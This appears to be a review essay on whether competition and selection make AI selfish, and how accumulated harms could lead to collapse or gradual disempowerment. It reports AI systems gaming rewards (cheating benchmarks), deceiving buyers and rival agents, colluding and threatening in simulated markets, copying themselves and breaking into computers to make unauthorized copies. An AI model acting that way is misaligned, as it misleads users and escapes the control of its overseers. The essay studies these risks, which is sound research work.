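Hendrycks saw little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, because he thought competition would leave developers with no real choice. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that the distinction matters more than anything else in his argument. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too and most dogs are gentle and obedient.

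### Dogs and wolves

Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others, so selection acts on dogs as it does on wolves. But people choose which dogs breed, which they don't do for wolves. A dog that attacks people rarely breeds, because people kill it or keep it from mating, so aggression that might help a wolf leaves a dog with fewer offspring.

Boudry and Friederich accused Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". To show that AI undergoes it, he used a broad meaning that includes breeding. He then predicted selfishness, which is typical only of blind selection, where nobody is choosing. They had a similar objection to his use of "selfish". A cocker spaniel's genes can be called selfish because they spread by giving the dog floppy ears that people find cute, but that doesn't make the dog dangerous.

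Biologists usually classify an animal as domestic if humans control its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case, since most of them choose their own mates. AI is clearly domestic by this test, at least for now. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release a successor to GPT-4, not because GPT-4 outcompeted its rivals and reproduced.

Domestic animals can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claimed only that the result depends on what the breeders want, so we can't infer selfishness from selection alone.

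They added that AI changes differently from living things. Engineers borrow ideas from rival companies and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, while natural selection works mostly through small changes passed from parent to offspring. This makes biology a less reliable guide to AI, but predictions based on it are not necessarily too pessimistic. Borrowing could also spread harmful but profitable behavior from one company's agents to everyone else's.

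### What the breeders want

Hendrycks could answer that a company under enough pressure will breed whatever sells, but Boudry and Friederich argued that what sells is often safe. Flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers care about arriving alive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the company. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, although critics had predicted that competition would weaken safety standards.

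In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay for a wider audience, Boudry (2025) applied the same reasoning to states. A government might want a robot that kills whomever it chooses, but no government wants one that kills its makers. Boudry also thought chatbot companies were already selecting against bad behavior, so strongly that some customers complained their products were boring.

In both examples the public was aware of the danger, which helps Boudry's side. A plane crash is public, and everyone knows which airline to blame. In the nuclear case, Boudry himself gave most of the credit to public fear of radiation, which led to strict regulation, so it is weak evidence for what buyers achieve by themselves. But when an AI agent quietly deceives a regulator, its owner may profit and the people it harms may never find out.

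Boudry and Friederich discussed two further differences. A nuclear regulator can list the main ways a reactor might fail, but AI has so many uses that nobody could list all its failures in advance. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand AI models. To the second point, they replied that breeders normally lack such understanding, as farmers bred animals and crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous.

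The potato example deserves more attention than it received. The poison came along with something else, though no farmer wanted or selected for poison. Breeders can therefore get a trait they would have rejected if they had checked for it.

They also considered an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness to survive. They thought this was nearly circular, since the AI would already have to be selfish. Selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively. The circularity is a fair criticism of anyone who uses selection to explain where selfishness comes from. But selection can spread a trait it did not create, and Christiano had suggested that training might produce influence-seeking behavior by accident.

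### How AI could go feral

Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that advanced AI systems would probably become selfish and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without human supervision, passed on their differences, and competed for computing power and money over many generations. Boudry and Friederich called this "going feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own.

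This could happen by mistake or on purpose. They borrowed a story from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos about "Robotic Park", a walled jungle in which millions of military robots fight for control of the factory that makes more robots. The winners reproduce, and each generation is deadlier than the last.

AI that escaped human control might also design its own successors. Boudry and Friederich pointed out that this would not be blind selection, because the AI would be choosing deliberately. That is a real difference from biological evolution, but people would still have lost control over which machines spread.

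In 2026 the argument moved to a leading scientific journal. Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, drew almost the same line, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in the open. Boudry answered that they had exaggerated how close the second kind was. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) gave several reasons for concern:

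- Breeders of complex AI can only test its outward behavior, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures.
- A deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to obtain new abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variations.
- In experiments, AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other computers to make unauthorized copies.

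Müller and colleagues conceded that evolution had not produced this copying. The copying removes one obstacle to an ecosystem scenario, but the copies would also have to differ in ways that affect their survival and that their own copies inherit. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) asked for measurable thresholds, because a regulator can't enforce a threshold if nobody knows how to locate it.

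In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that "deception" is a misleading word for what language models do. A moth with false eyes on its wings has a stake in fooling birds, because its genes spread if the trick works. He argued that a model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anybody. This is doubtful for commercial AI. If a sales agent wins customers by misleading them, its owner has a reason to keep it and other companies have a reason to copy it, even if the model doesn't want anything.

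The two sides are closer on policy than their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he pointed out that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

### Cowen's demand for a model

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he didn't understand why Hendrycks found his own argument so strong. Hendrycks was putting the probability of doom above 80%. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not built one.

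Cowen wanted it to include two effects. First, people spread the AIs that please them, at least in the early years, and few of us want a ruthless assistant. Second, people can give AIs contracts that reward good work, as they do with human agents. In economic theory, an agent that doesn't mind risk will do exactly what the employer wants if it bears all the gains and losses from its decisions. A more cautious agent will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. If AIs shirked altogether, he expected people to stop investing in them.

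We can add the first effect to the earlier example of agents with and without a constraint against breaking the law. Suppose an unconstrained agent leaves 1.1 copies for every copy a constrained one leaves if its users don't notice what it is doing, but only 0.6 if they notice, because many of them drop it. If users notice with probability *p*, its average fitness is 1.1(1 − *p*) + 0.6*p*, or 1.1 − 0.5*p*.

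| Chance that users notice | Fitness of unconstrained agents |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.95 |

The constrained agents have a fitness of 1.00, so selection favors them once users notice more than one time in five. Cowen's point is therefore a good one, but it depends on people seeing what the agent did and disliking it. If the agent cheats somebody else for its user's benefit, the user may notice and be pleased.

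Contracts are harder to apply to AIs, because an AI with no property can't lose a bonus or pay damages as a human agent can. But a contract or a liability law can still apply to the company that owns the AI, and this would lower the fitness of unconstrained agents in much the same way.

Nobody seems to have built the complete model Cowen asked for. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) took a step toward it by deriving three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' mathematical models of populations and ecosystems.

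Objections to Hendrycks fall into two groups, matching the two quantities in the earlier example. Buyers' preferences, contracts, liability and regulation affect *s*, the advantage of unconstrained agents, and so determine the strength and direction of selection. Developers' ability to test, repair and withdraw their systems affects *r*, the rate at which they correct the effects of selection. Opaque models and self-copying agents would reduce *r* regardless of what buyers wanted.

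Breeders got gentle dogs because they wanted them and could decide which dogs mated. For the comparison to hold for AI, a developer would need both the motive and the control, and might have only one. The comparison is also limited because people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves, as the NESS (2026), a skeptics' group, noted.

### Training models to win over an audience

Some researchers have begun to test directly whether competition makes AI behave worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

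The audience was another AI model playing 20 different people, and it chose between two messages at a time. El and Zou used two training methods. In the first, each model learned to imitate its own winning messages. In the second, it also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful throughout. A separate AI model then judged how often the messages were misleading or harmful.

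| Share of messages judged false or misleading | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
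| Social media posts, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in campaigns and encouragement of harmful behavior on social media. Across all five measures, bad behavior rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. Some of the errors were small. One model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

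The best-known result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more false posts in every hundred. Llama's social media posts became both more truthful and more popular with training. In sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with 14% more misrepresentation, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

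Deception also did not always rise along with success. Training on winning pitches made Qwen's sales pitches over 50% more likely to mislead, but hardly more likely to beat the original model's. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so some of the increase in deception might come from further training of any sort. Training a model on messages picked at random would help to settle this. El and Zou did check the gains in persuasion with human readers, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 cases.

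No exact replication seems to have appeared, but two related experiments in 2026 had broadly similar results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained AI agents to bargain with one another and rewarded them only for getting a good deal. The agents became more deceptive. Their language stayed bland, but they made offers so poor that the other side should have walked away.

In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against each other for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions after each attempt. They increasingly misrepresented what they could do, and won more contracts as a result. But their deception rates were already above 84% before any rewriting. Telling agents that deception was allowed made them fabricate more but didn't help them win.

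All of these experiments changed individual models or agents, so they are closer to the first part of Christiano's story, in which training improves a score at the expense of what people wanted, than to competition among designs that spread or die out.

### Populations of agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, came closer to what Hendrycks described. They set up populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. New agents with altered copies of the five most profitable agents' instructions replaced those that ran out of money.

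Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer, so it had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. In the other market, there was no fine, but each token (a short piece of text) cost one unit, so an agent lost money on any answer longer than 100 tokens. In a control without money, the experiment removed two agents at random every round.

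| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the control, random rewriting tended, if anything, to make the agents more careful, although the change was not statistically significant. In the second market, charging for tokens made them less careful, because agents that showed their work were more accurate but went bankrupt sooner. Some of the surviving instructions told agents not to write a single word. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from one original agent.

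The agents never learned the rules of their market and had no memory, so they couldn't have been scheming. Pilgrim and colleagues compared the survivors to Hendrycks's selfish AI because these agents kept their costs low while giving useless answers.

Boudry could also cite this experiment as support. The market that penalized errors produced accurate agents, just as a breeder who selects for gentleness gets gentle dogs. The other market differed only in paying the same for right and wrong answers. Real buyers would usually notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The danger is greater where nobody checks the answers, and there the agents resemble the poisonous potato, because the market never rewarded errors as such.

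The researchers used only one model and one kind of task. An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes suggests that selection might work differently on other models. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game about giving to others and let the top half of each generation advise the next. Over ten generations, cooperation grew among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running on GPT-4o, and didn't reliably grow among those running on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no control, so Vallinder and Hughes couldn't tell how much of these changes came from selection.

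The clearest result against selfishness comes from *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), which simulated prehistoric hunter-gatherers using AI agents with different moral characters. Over 20 runs, cooperative agents did best and selfish ones did badly. But the agents were roughly equal and needed one another's help, conditions under which Hendrycks expected AIs to cooperate. The simulation didn't test the case he doubted, whether AIs would cooperate with people who had little to offer them.

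Competition can also change behavior without any selection. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents running rival vending machine businesses for a simulated year. In 20 runs with 13 models, the agents sent each other 2,583 emails, of which 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade this.

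An agent that had recently received a bad email from a rival had 65% higher odds of sending one back, and low stock raised the odds by 58%. The low-stock result was weaker when other AI models judged the emails. About two-thirds of the bad emails were simply false, and many may have been honest mistakes. The agent's reasoning was recorded for 218 of the bad emails, and only 33 of those showed clear intent.

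The odds of a bad email fell by about 10% every 30 days, which would leave them at roughly a quarter of their original level after a year. More capable models were no worse than weaker ones. These results fit poorly with the expectation that competition makes agents steadily more ruthless, but every business had rivals, so the study can't show how much competition contributed to the bad emails.

### Cheating rates and what they leave out

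Models already on the market differ widely in how often they engage in "reward hacking", which means getting a good score without doing the task. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of this behavior across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and two of Anthropic's Claude models in 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

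CheatBench, a test from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, produced a similar ranking of models to Gray Swan's test but different cheating rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* listed Grok at 78% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 11%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's test. How often a model cheats therefore depends partly on the tasks, so it would be a mistake to compare one company's figure for last year with another's for this year.

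In Lewontin's terms, this is good evidence of variation. Gray Swan added that models often learn to cheat in training, when developers reward them for passing a check, so developers who reuse the same checks might pass the habit on to later models. But the figures don't show whether cheating helps a model spread.

For example, suppose Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal numbers of users. The average user's model would cheat 31.8% of the time. If Astra's user base then grew by 20% and Flash's by 10%, the average would fall to 30.5%. If the growth rates were reversed, it would rise to 33.1%. Gray Swan's results are equally consistent with both outcomes.

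Making the models cheat less could matter more than either. If Flash grew faster but Google halved Flash's cheating rate in the next version, the average would fall to about 17%. The low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models suggest that developers can keep cheating rare when they try. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps too.

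To find out whether cheating spreads, researchers would need to track how much people use each model over several years and give every new version the same tests. They would have to control for price and ability, since a model that cheats might be popular because it is cheap. They would also want to know whether customers stop using a model when they catch it cheating, and whether companies train new models on the output of models that cheat.

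Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would need particular attention. iAfrica reported that those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst cheaters in Gray Swan's test. Their developers can release a better version, but they can't recall the copies that people already have. These models are still far from feral, since people decide whether to copy them, but their developers no longer control which versions spread. Download counts alone wouldn't show which copies people keep, modify and pass on.

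## How many smaller harms could add up to collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that AI harms such as fraud, lost jobs and surveillance could gradually weaken a society until a shock made it collapse permanently. This could happen even without selfish AI or machines that copy themselves. She called this accumulative risk and contrasted it with "decisive" risk, which comes from one abrupt event, such as an attack by a superintelligent machine.

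Many researchers treated existential risks and social harms as separate subjects. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, said that his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not think were "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh agreed that most social harms do not threaten anyone's survival on their own, but argued that they could add up, just as individually trivial greenhouse gas emissions together change the climate.

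### Shocks, connections and thresholds

Kasirzadeh used systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another, and concentrated on the economy, politics and the military. In her account, a small disturbance starts in one place and spreads to connected systems. It grows as those systems build on the error or feed it back to where it started. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

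In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Systems can also be connected in hidden ways. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warned that whole sectors might come to rely on the same few AI models. If farms used the same model for irrigation, pest control and deliveries, a single fault could disrupt all three.

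Kasirzadeh's paper contains no equations, but an invented example shows how steady pressure can lead to sudden collapse. Suppose we measure the damage to a society, *D*, on a scale from 0 to 100. New harms add to it every year, and people repair it at a yearly rate of 0.4 × *D* × (1 − *D*/100). When damage is light, they repair nearly 40% of it a year. But damage wears down their ability to repair it, and at 100 they can't repair anything.

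| New harm per year | Level at which damage settles | Sudden shock needed for collapse | Time for half of a small shock to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 10 | 80 | 2.2 years |
| 6.4 | 20 | 60 | 2.9 years |
| 8.4 | 30 | 40 | 4.3 years |
| 9.6 | 40 | 20 | 8.7 years |

Raising the yearly harm from 8.4 to 9.6, an increase of one-seventh, halves the shock needed for collapse. People would notice somewhat more damage but might not notice how much of their safety margin had gone. If new harm rises above 10 a year, repairs can never catch up, and the society collapses without any shock.

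Now suppose that people always repair 40% of the damage each year, however bad it gets. With 9.6 of new harm a year, damage would settle at 24, and the society would recover from a shock of any size. So to judge whether harms are leading toward collapse, we need to know both how many there are and whether they reduce people's ability to repair the damage.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh set her main scenario in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. She called it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its ingredients:

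- **Manipulation.** Personalized propaganda and convincing fake recordings make rational public debate nearly impossible. Each successful deception leaves people more open to the next.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals break into household devices, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer be sure that a message came from a friend.
- **Surveillance and loss of trust.** Democracies adopt the methods of authoritarian states, and people change their behavior because somebody might be watching.
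- **Economic destabilization.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Corporate resistance to taxes has prevented an adequate basic income. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
- **Rights infringement.** AI systems profile people unfairly, and fear of them discourages dissent.

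Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and the resulting disorder ends in war.

One chain of events in this story begins with a hacked refrigerator. Hackers first use devices like this to steal identities, which harms the victims but poses little threat to civilization. They then link many devices into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that can flood a target with traffic. The attacks grow more sophisticated and reach power grids and communication networks. Blackouts bring down financial markets that AI-driven manipulation has already made unstable, and people riot. Years of propaganda have left the public too divided and distrustful to restore order. Governments busy with crises at home can't organize a global response, and regional conflicts become larger wars.

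The first steps are familiar crimes, but the later ones need more evidence. Flooding a power company's network with traffic is different from switching off the power, and a country can have a blackout or a market crash without going to war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence, including the last step, where recovery fails. Proof that criminals can hijack refrigerators, for example, is very little help in judging whether nations could restore order after a blackout.

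The trigger is also a poor illustration of the theory. Kasirzadeh wrote that a modest disturbance could be enough to cause collapse once society had become fragile, but a simultaneous attack on three continents is enormous. It might devastate a healthy society too, in which case the earlier harms would explain little. A better illustration would be a regional blackout that led to collapse in 2040, when people had easily got through a similar one in 2025.

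### Collapse is not the same as disempowerment

Institutions stop working in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but under gradual disempowerment factories and government offices may work better than ever while people lose their say over what these institutions do. Sienicki and Sienicki drew the same distinction, noting that permanent disempowerment could coexist with material prosperity. Economic output might therefore keep rising under disempowerment but plunge in a collapse. Survivors could also say when a collapse happened, whereas disempowerment may have no such date.

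The remedies can even conflict. A power company could use AI to repair its grid without human engineers. If the AI worked reliably, blackouts would be shorter and collapse less likely, but the company would have one less reason to care what engineers wanted.

The closest earlier idea to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is the "bang" in the second part of Christiano's essay, where a war or disaster sets off failures across a society that depends on AI. Christiano's scenario involves machines that have been seeking influence all along, which Kasirzadeh's doesn't require. Kulveit and colleagues quoted her hypothesis in their review of earlier work, though their own argument doesn't need a triggering shock.

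Later writers have sometimes merged the two ideas. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, mapped how six kinds of catastrophe might unfold, from a source of danger through an event to the final harm. One of the six was "gradual loss of control", which Chin defined much as Kasirzadeh had, as small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. But Chin based the flowchart for it on a story of gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes over people's jobs and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The "event" in this pathway is the displacement of human labor, which could take decades.

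This affects which safeguards someone using the flowchart would choose. A basic income would help people who lost their jobs, but it wouldn't stop a blackout from spreading.

Chin's classification fits Kasirzadeh's idea better than the flowchart does. Chin describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents, and "non-linear", meaning that minor failures can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work as intended. Chin also observes that developers can do little about this danger at its source, because it comes from generally capable AI, which people want. Most safeguards would have to come later, as society adopts the technology.

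Chin used as a precedent the flash crash of 2010, which came after traders had spent years automating. The crash is good evidence that slow adoption can create the conditions for a sudden failure, but it doesn't suggest that such a failure could be permanent, because prices recovered within half an hour. Chin modeled only one scenario for each risk and did not estimate how likely or severe any of them was.

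### Do crises weaken a society or teach it?

Kasirzadeh considered the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replied that the modern world is far more connected, and pointed to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic does show how fast harm can spread, but the world recovered, and connections between countries also helped deliver vaccines and money.

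Even ancient collapses may have been less final than they look. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, a study of communities in what is now the American Southwest, noted that breaks in the archaeological record may often reflect a change in how people lived rather than a fall in population. Kasirzadeh gave good reasons why a modern collapse might spread worldwide, but weaker ones why nobody could ever rebuild afterward. If the collapse were not permanent, it would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. She allowed for this by mentioning a weaker version of her hypothesis, about "catastrophic" risk.

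A more basic objection is that crises can make societies stronger. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a mathematical account of why capitalism has survived so many crises, assumes that people learn from near misses, so each repeat of a familiar kind of crisis is less likely to cause collapse. Let *q* be the chance that the first crisis of some kind causes collapse, and suppose each later one is at most δ times as likely to do so as the one before, with δ less than 1. The total chance of collapse from crises of that kind is then at most *q*/(1 − δ), however many occur. If *q* is 1% and δ is one-half, the total never exceeds 2%.

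In the same model, predictions of collapse are self-defeating because they alarm people into preventing it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly complained that Kasirzadeh included only feedback that makes things worse and left out the protest and conflict that might stop the decline.

The result depends on the assumption that people learn from near misses, and it covers only familiar kinds of crisis. If AI kept creating new kinds, each would carry its own 2% risk. People also have to notice a near miss to learn from it, and Kate Vredenburgh (2025), a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explained why they might not.

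Her example was banking, where banks held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures didn't prompt stricter rules, and the loans hid how fragile the banks had become as a group. The system coped with shocks until reserves were too low, and then it failed suddenly.

This affects how governments decide what to permit. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, a government should avoid any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Suppose the limit is 1%. A new AI system with a 0.01% chance of causing catastrophe would be permitted, and so would 200 such systems if officials considered them one by one, even though together they carry a risk of about 2%. Vredenburgh pointed out that the principle doesn't determine whether to judge choices separately or together.

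Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose article on AI survival Vredenburgh was discussing, agreed that this is a serious political problem but thought the principle could handle it in theory. Each year of AI development makes further development more likely and harder to reverse, so a careful government would count those later effects when deciding what to allow now. At some point the total risk would cross the limit, though they admitted that in practice it would be hard to tell when.

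They also noted that AIs might gather power gradually and then destroy humanity all at once, so a slow build-up doesn't have to end in the sort of collapse Kasirzadeh described.

### Looking for a warning sign

Kasirzadeh anticipated the complaint that nobody could track so many small harms. She answered that her model's complexity was an advantage, because it showed what needed watching. She proposed a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share what they found, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. But she left open what the critical thresholds are and which early warnings would show that one was near, so regulators could use her theory to decide what to monitor but not yet when to act. She also called for computer simulations to test the hypothesis.

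The invented example suggests measuring how long a society takes to recover from small shocks. As the society in the table nears its limit, the time for half of a small shock to fade rises from 2.2 years to 8.7. Ecologists look for the same slowing in nature. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*, a review of models that combine people with their surroundings, reported that systems near a tipping point take longer to recover from disturbances. Including human behavior can mute the usual warning signals, though in many of the models social data gave better warning than environmental data.

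*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* searched for such signals in archaeological records, and says researchers have rarely looked for them in human societies. The Pueblo study's title is more encouraging, since it says resilience fell before those societies changed. But slow recovery can't warn of every collapse. In the table, a shock of more than 80 would destroy even the healthiest society, which would have shown no sign of trouble.

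Showing that AI caused a decline would be harder still. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an imagined user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many conversations the user may find it harder to consider other explanations. A test that checks replies one at a time would miss this. If the user became lonelier, the chatbot might be the cause, or the user might have turned to it because they were already lonely. Li, Jiang and Liu stressed that repeated use isn't harmful in itself, and that researchers have to follow people over time to find out whether it does harm.

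*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a whole country's resilience to AI risks, covering how exposed it is, how well it could respond to an emergency, and what it is doing to prepare. A trial on Australia found room for improvement in stockpiles for health emergencies and in government cybersecurity. But the trial couldn't establish whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. It covered only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, so it left out most of Kasirzadeh's scenario. It also described a single moment, and showing that resilience is eroding would require repeating it for years.

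Vredenburgh recommended borrowing another tool from banking, the stress test, in which a regulator checks whether a bank could survive a sudden shock. Such tests could reveal fragility that doesn't show in day-to-day results. For example, a hospital could switch off its AI scheduling software for a day each year, with safeguards for patients, and record how long staff took to get appointments running normally by hand. If that time grew from two hours to ten over several years, the hospital would be losing its ability to recover, even if its ordinary performance had improved. If the time stayed the same while the hospital used more and more AI, that would be evidence against Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, at least for that hospital.

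## Why institutions might stop serving people they no longer need

Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that institutions might stop treating people well once they no longer need them. A hospital could, for example, have machines that do all the work, software that never fails, and funding from a tax on AI companies. It wouldn't be fragile, unlike a hospital that can't cope without its scheduling software. But it would have no nurses who could strike over unsafe conditions, and the government that funds it would gain nothing when a patient got well enough to go back to work.

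### The argument in six claims

The paper sets out its case in six claims, which come to roughly this:

1. Governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way by steering them on purpose, and also simply by being needed.
3. If these systems rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
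4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. For example, a company that profits from gambling addicts could use AI to find them sooner.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all get worse together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

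In their first claim, Kulveit and colleagues didn't say that today's institutions are just or that they satisfy everybody. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, objects that the argument still depends on how well institutions serve people now, because institutions must be good enough to correct their own mistakes. If they are worse than Kulveit and colleagues assume, people have less to lose but also less chance of fixing anything.

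### Steering on purpose and being needed

People steer institutions explicitly by voting and shopping, and also by striking, boycotting companies or giving money to causes. Implicit alignment comes from institutions needing people. A government that wants engineers has to build schools, whether or not anyone campaigns for them.

Kulveit and colleagues thought implicit alignment was more important than explicit control. Most of what happens in an economy comes from people going to work and buying what they like, and very little comes from boycotts or donations. A dictator who ignores elections still needs soldiers who obey and officials who turn up. Explicit control often depends on implicit alignment too, since a strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. They added that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to recognize because nobody has ever seen a society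 without it.

For the same reason, the claim is hard to test. In the comments under *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a post that Kulveit wrote soon after the paper, one reader asked why modern economies already support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another answered that workers care about relatives who can't work. Many of these people can also vote. So institutions look after people for reasons other than usefulness. But all of these people live among a majority whom the economy does need, and nobody knows how they would fare if the economy stopped needing that majority.

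### An economy that doesn't need workers or customers

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and the share paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. These percentages total more than 100% because they divide the same output in different ways, by who buys it and by who earns from it. People therefore do most of the producing and most of the buying in the US economy.

Kulveit and colleagues used coffee as an example. Farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly looking after their own interests, make sure that a customer in a rich country can always get a cup. The customer can afford it mainly because somebody pays them to do useful work.

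Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. AI might do both, and it might also do any new job the displaced worker would have moved into. Pay might not fall at first. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before machines take over the last tasks, so a decade of rising pay would be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

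Besides competition between companies, labor rules, taxes and expectations would speed up the shift from human workers to AI. Employers have to follow minimum wage and safety rules for human workers, and governments tax what those workers earn, but few such costs apply to AI. If students expect AI to read X-rays soon, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals that can't find radiologists will buy AI.

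Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have less and less influence over the economy. Suppose consumer spending starts at 70% of output and grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 30 years, people can buy about 2.4 times as much as before, but their spending is less than 10% of output. By then, most businesses would be serving something other than households. Kulveit and colleagues considered this an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct its own resources.

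In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI companies would compete with them for land, energy and raw materials. If the price of land and energy rose by 5% a year in the same example, the same share of people's spending would buy about 44% less of either after 30 years. Entertainment might cost almost nothing, but suppliers of food and housing might find other customers who pay more.

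### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

The paper describes culture as a collection of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Some spread because they are useful, like recipes, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But a belief that badly damaged a community tended to disappear along with it, which limited the harm the belief could do. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what circulates, an idea could flourish while the people who hold it suffer.

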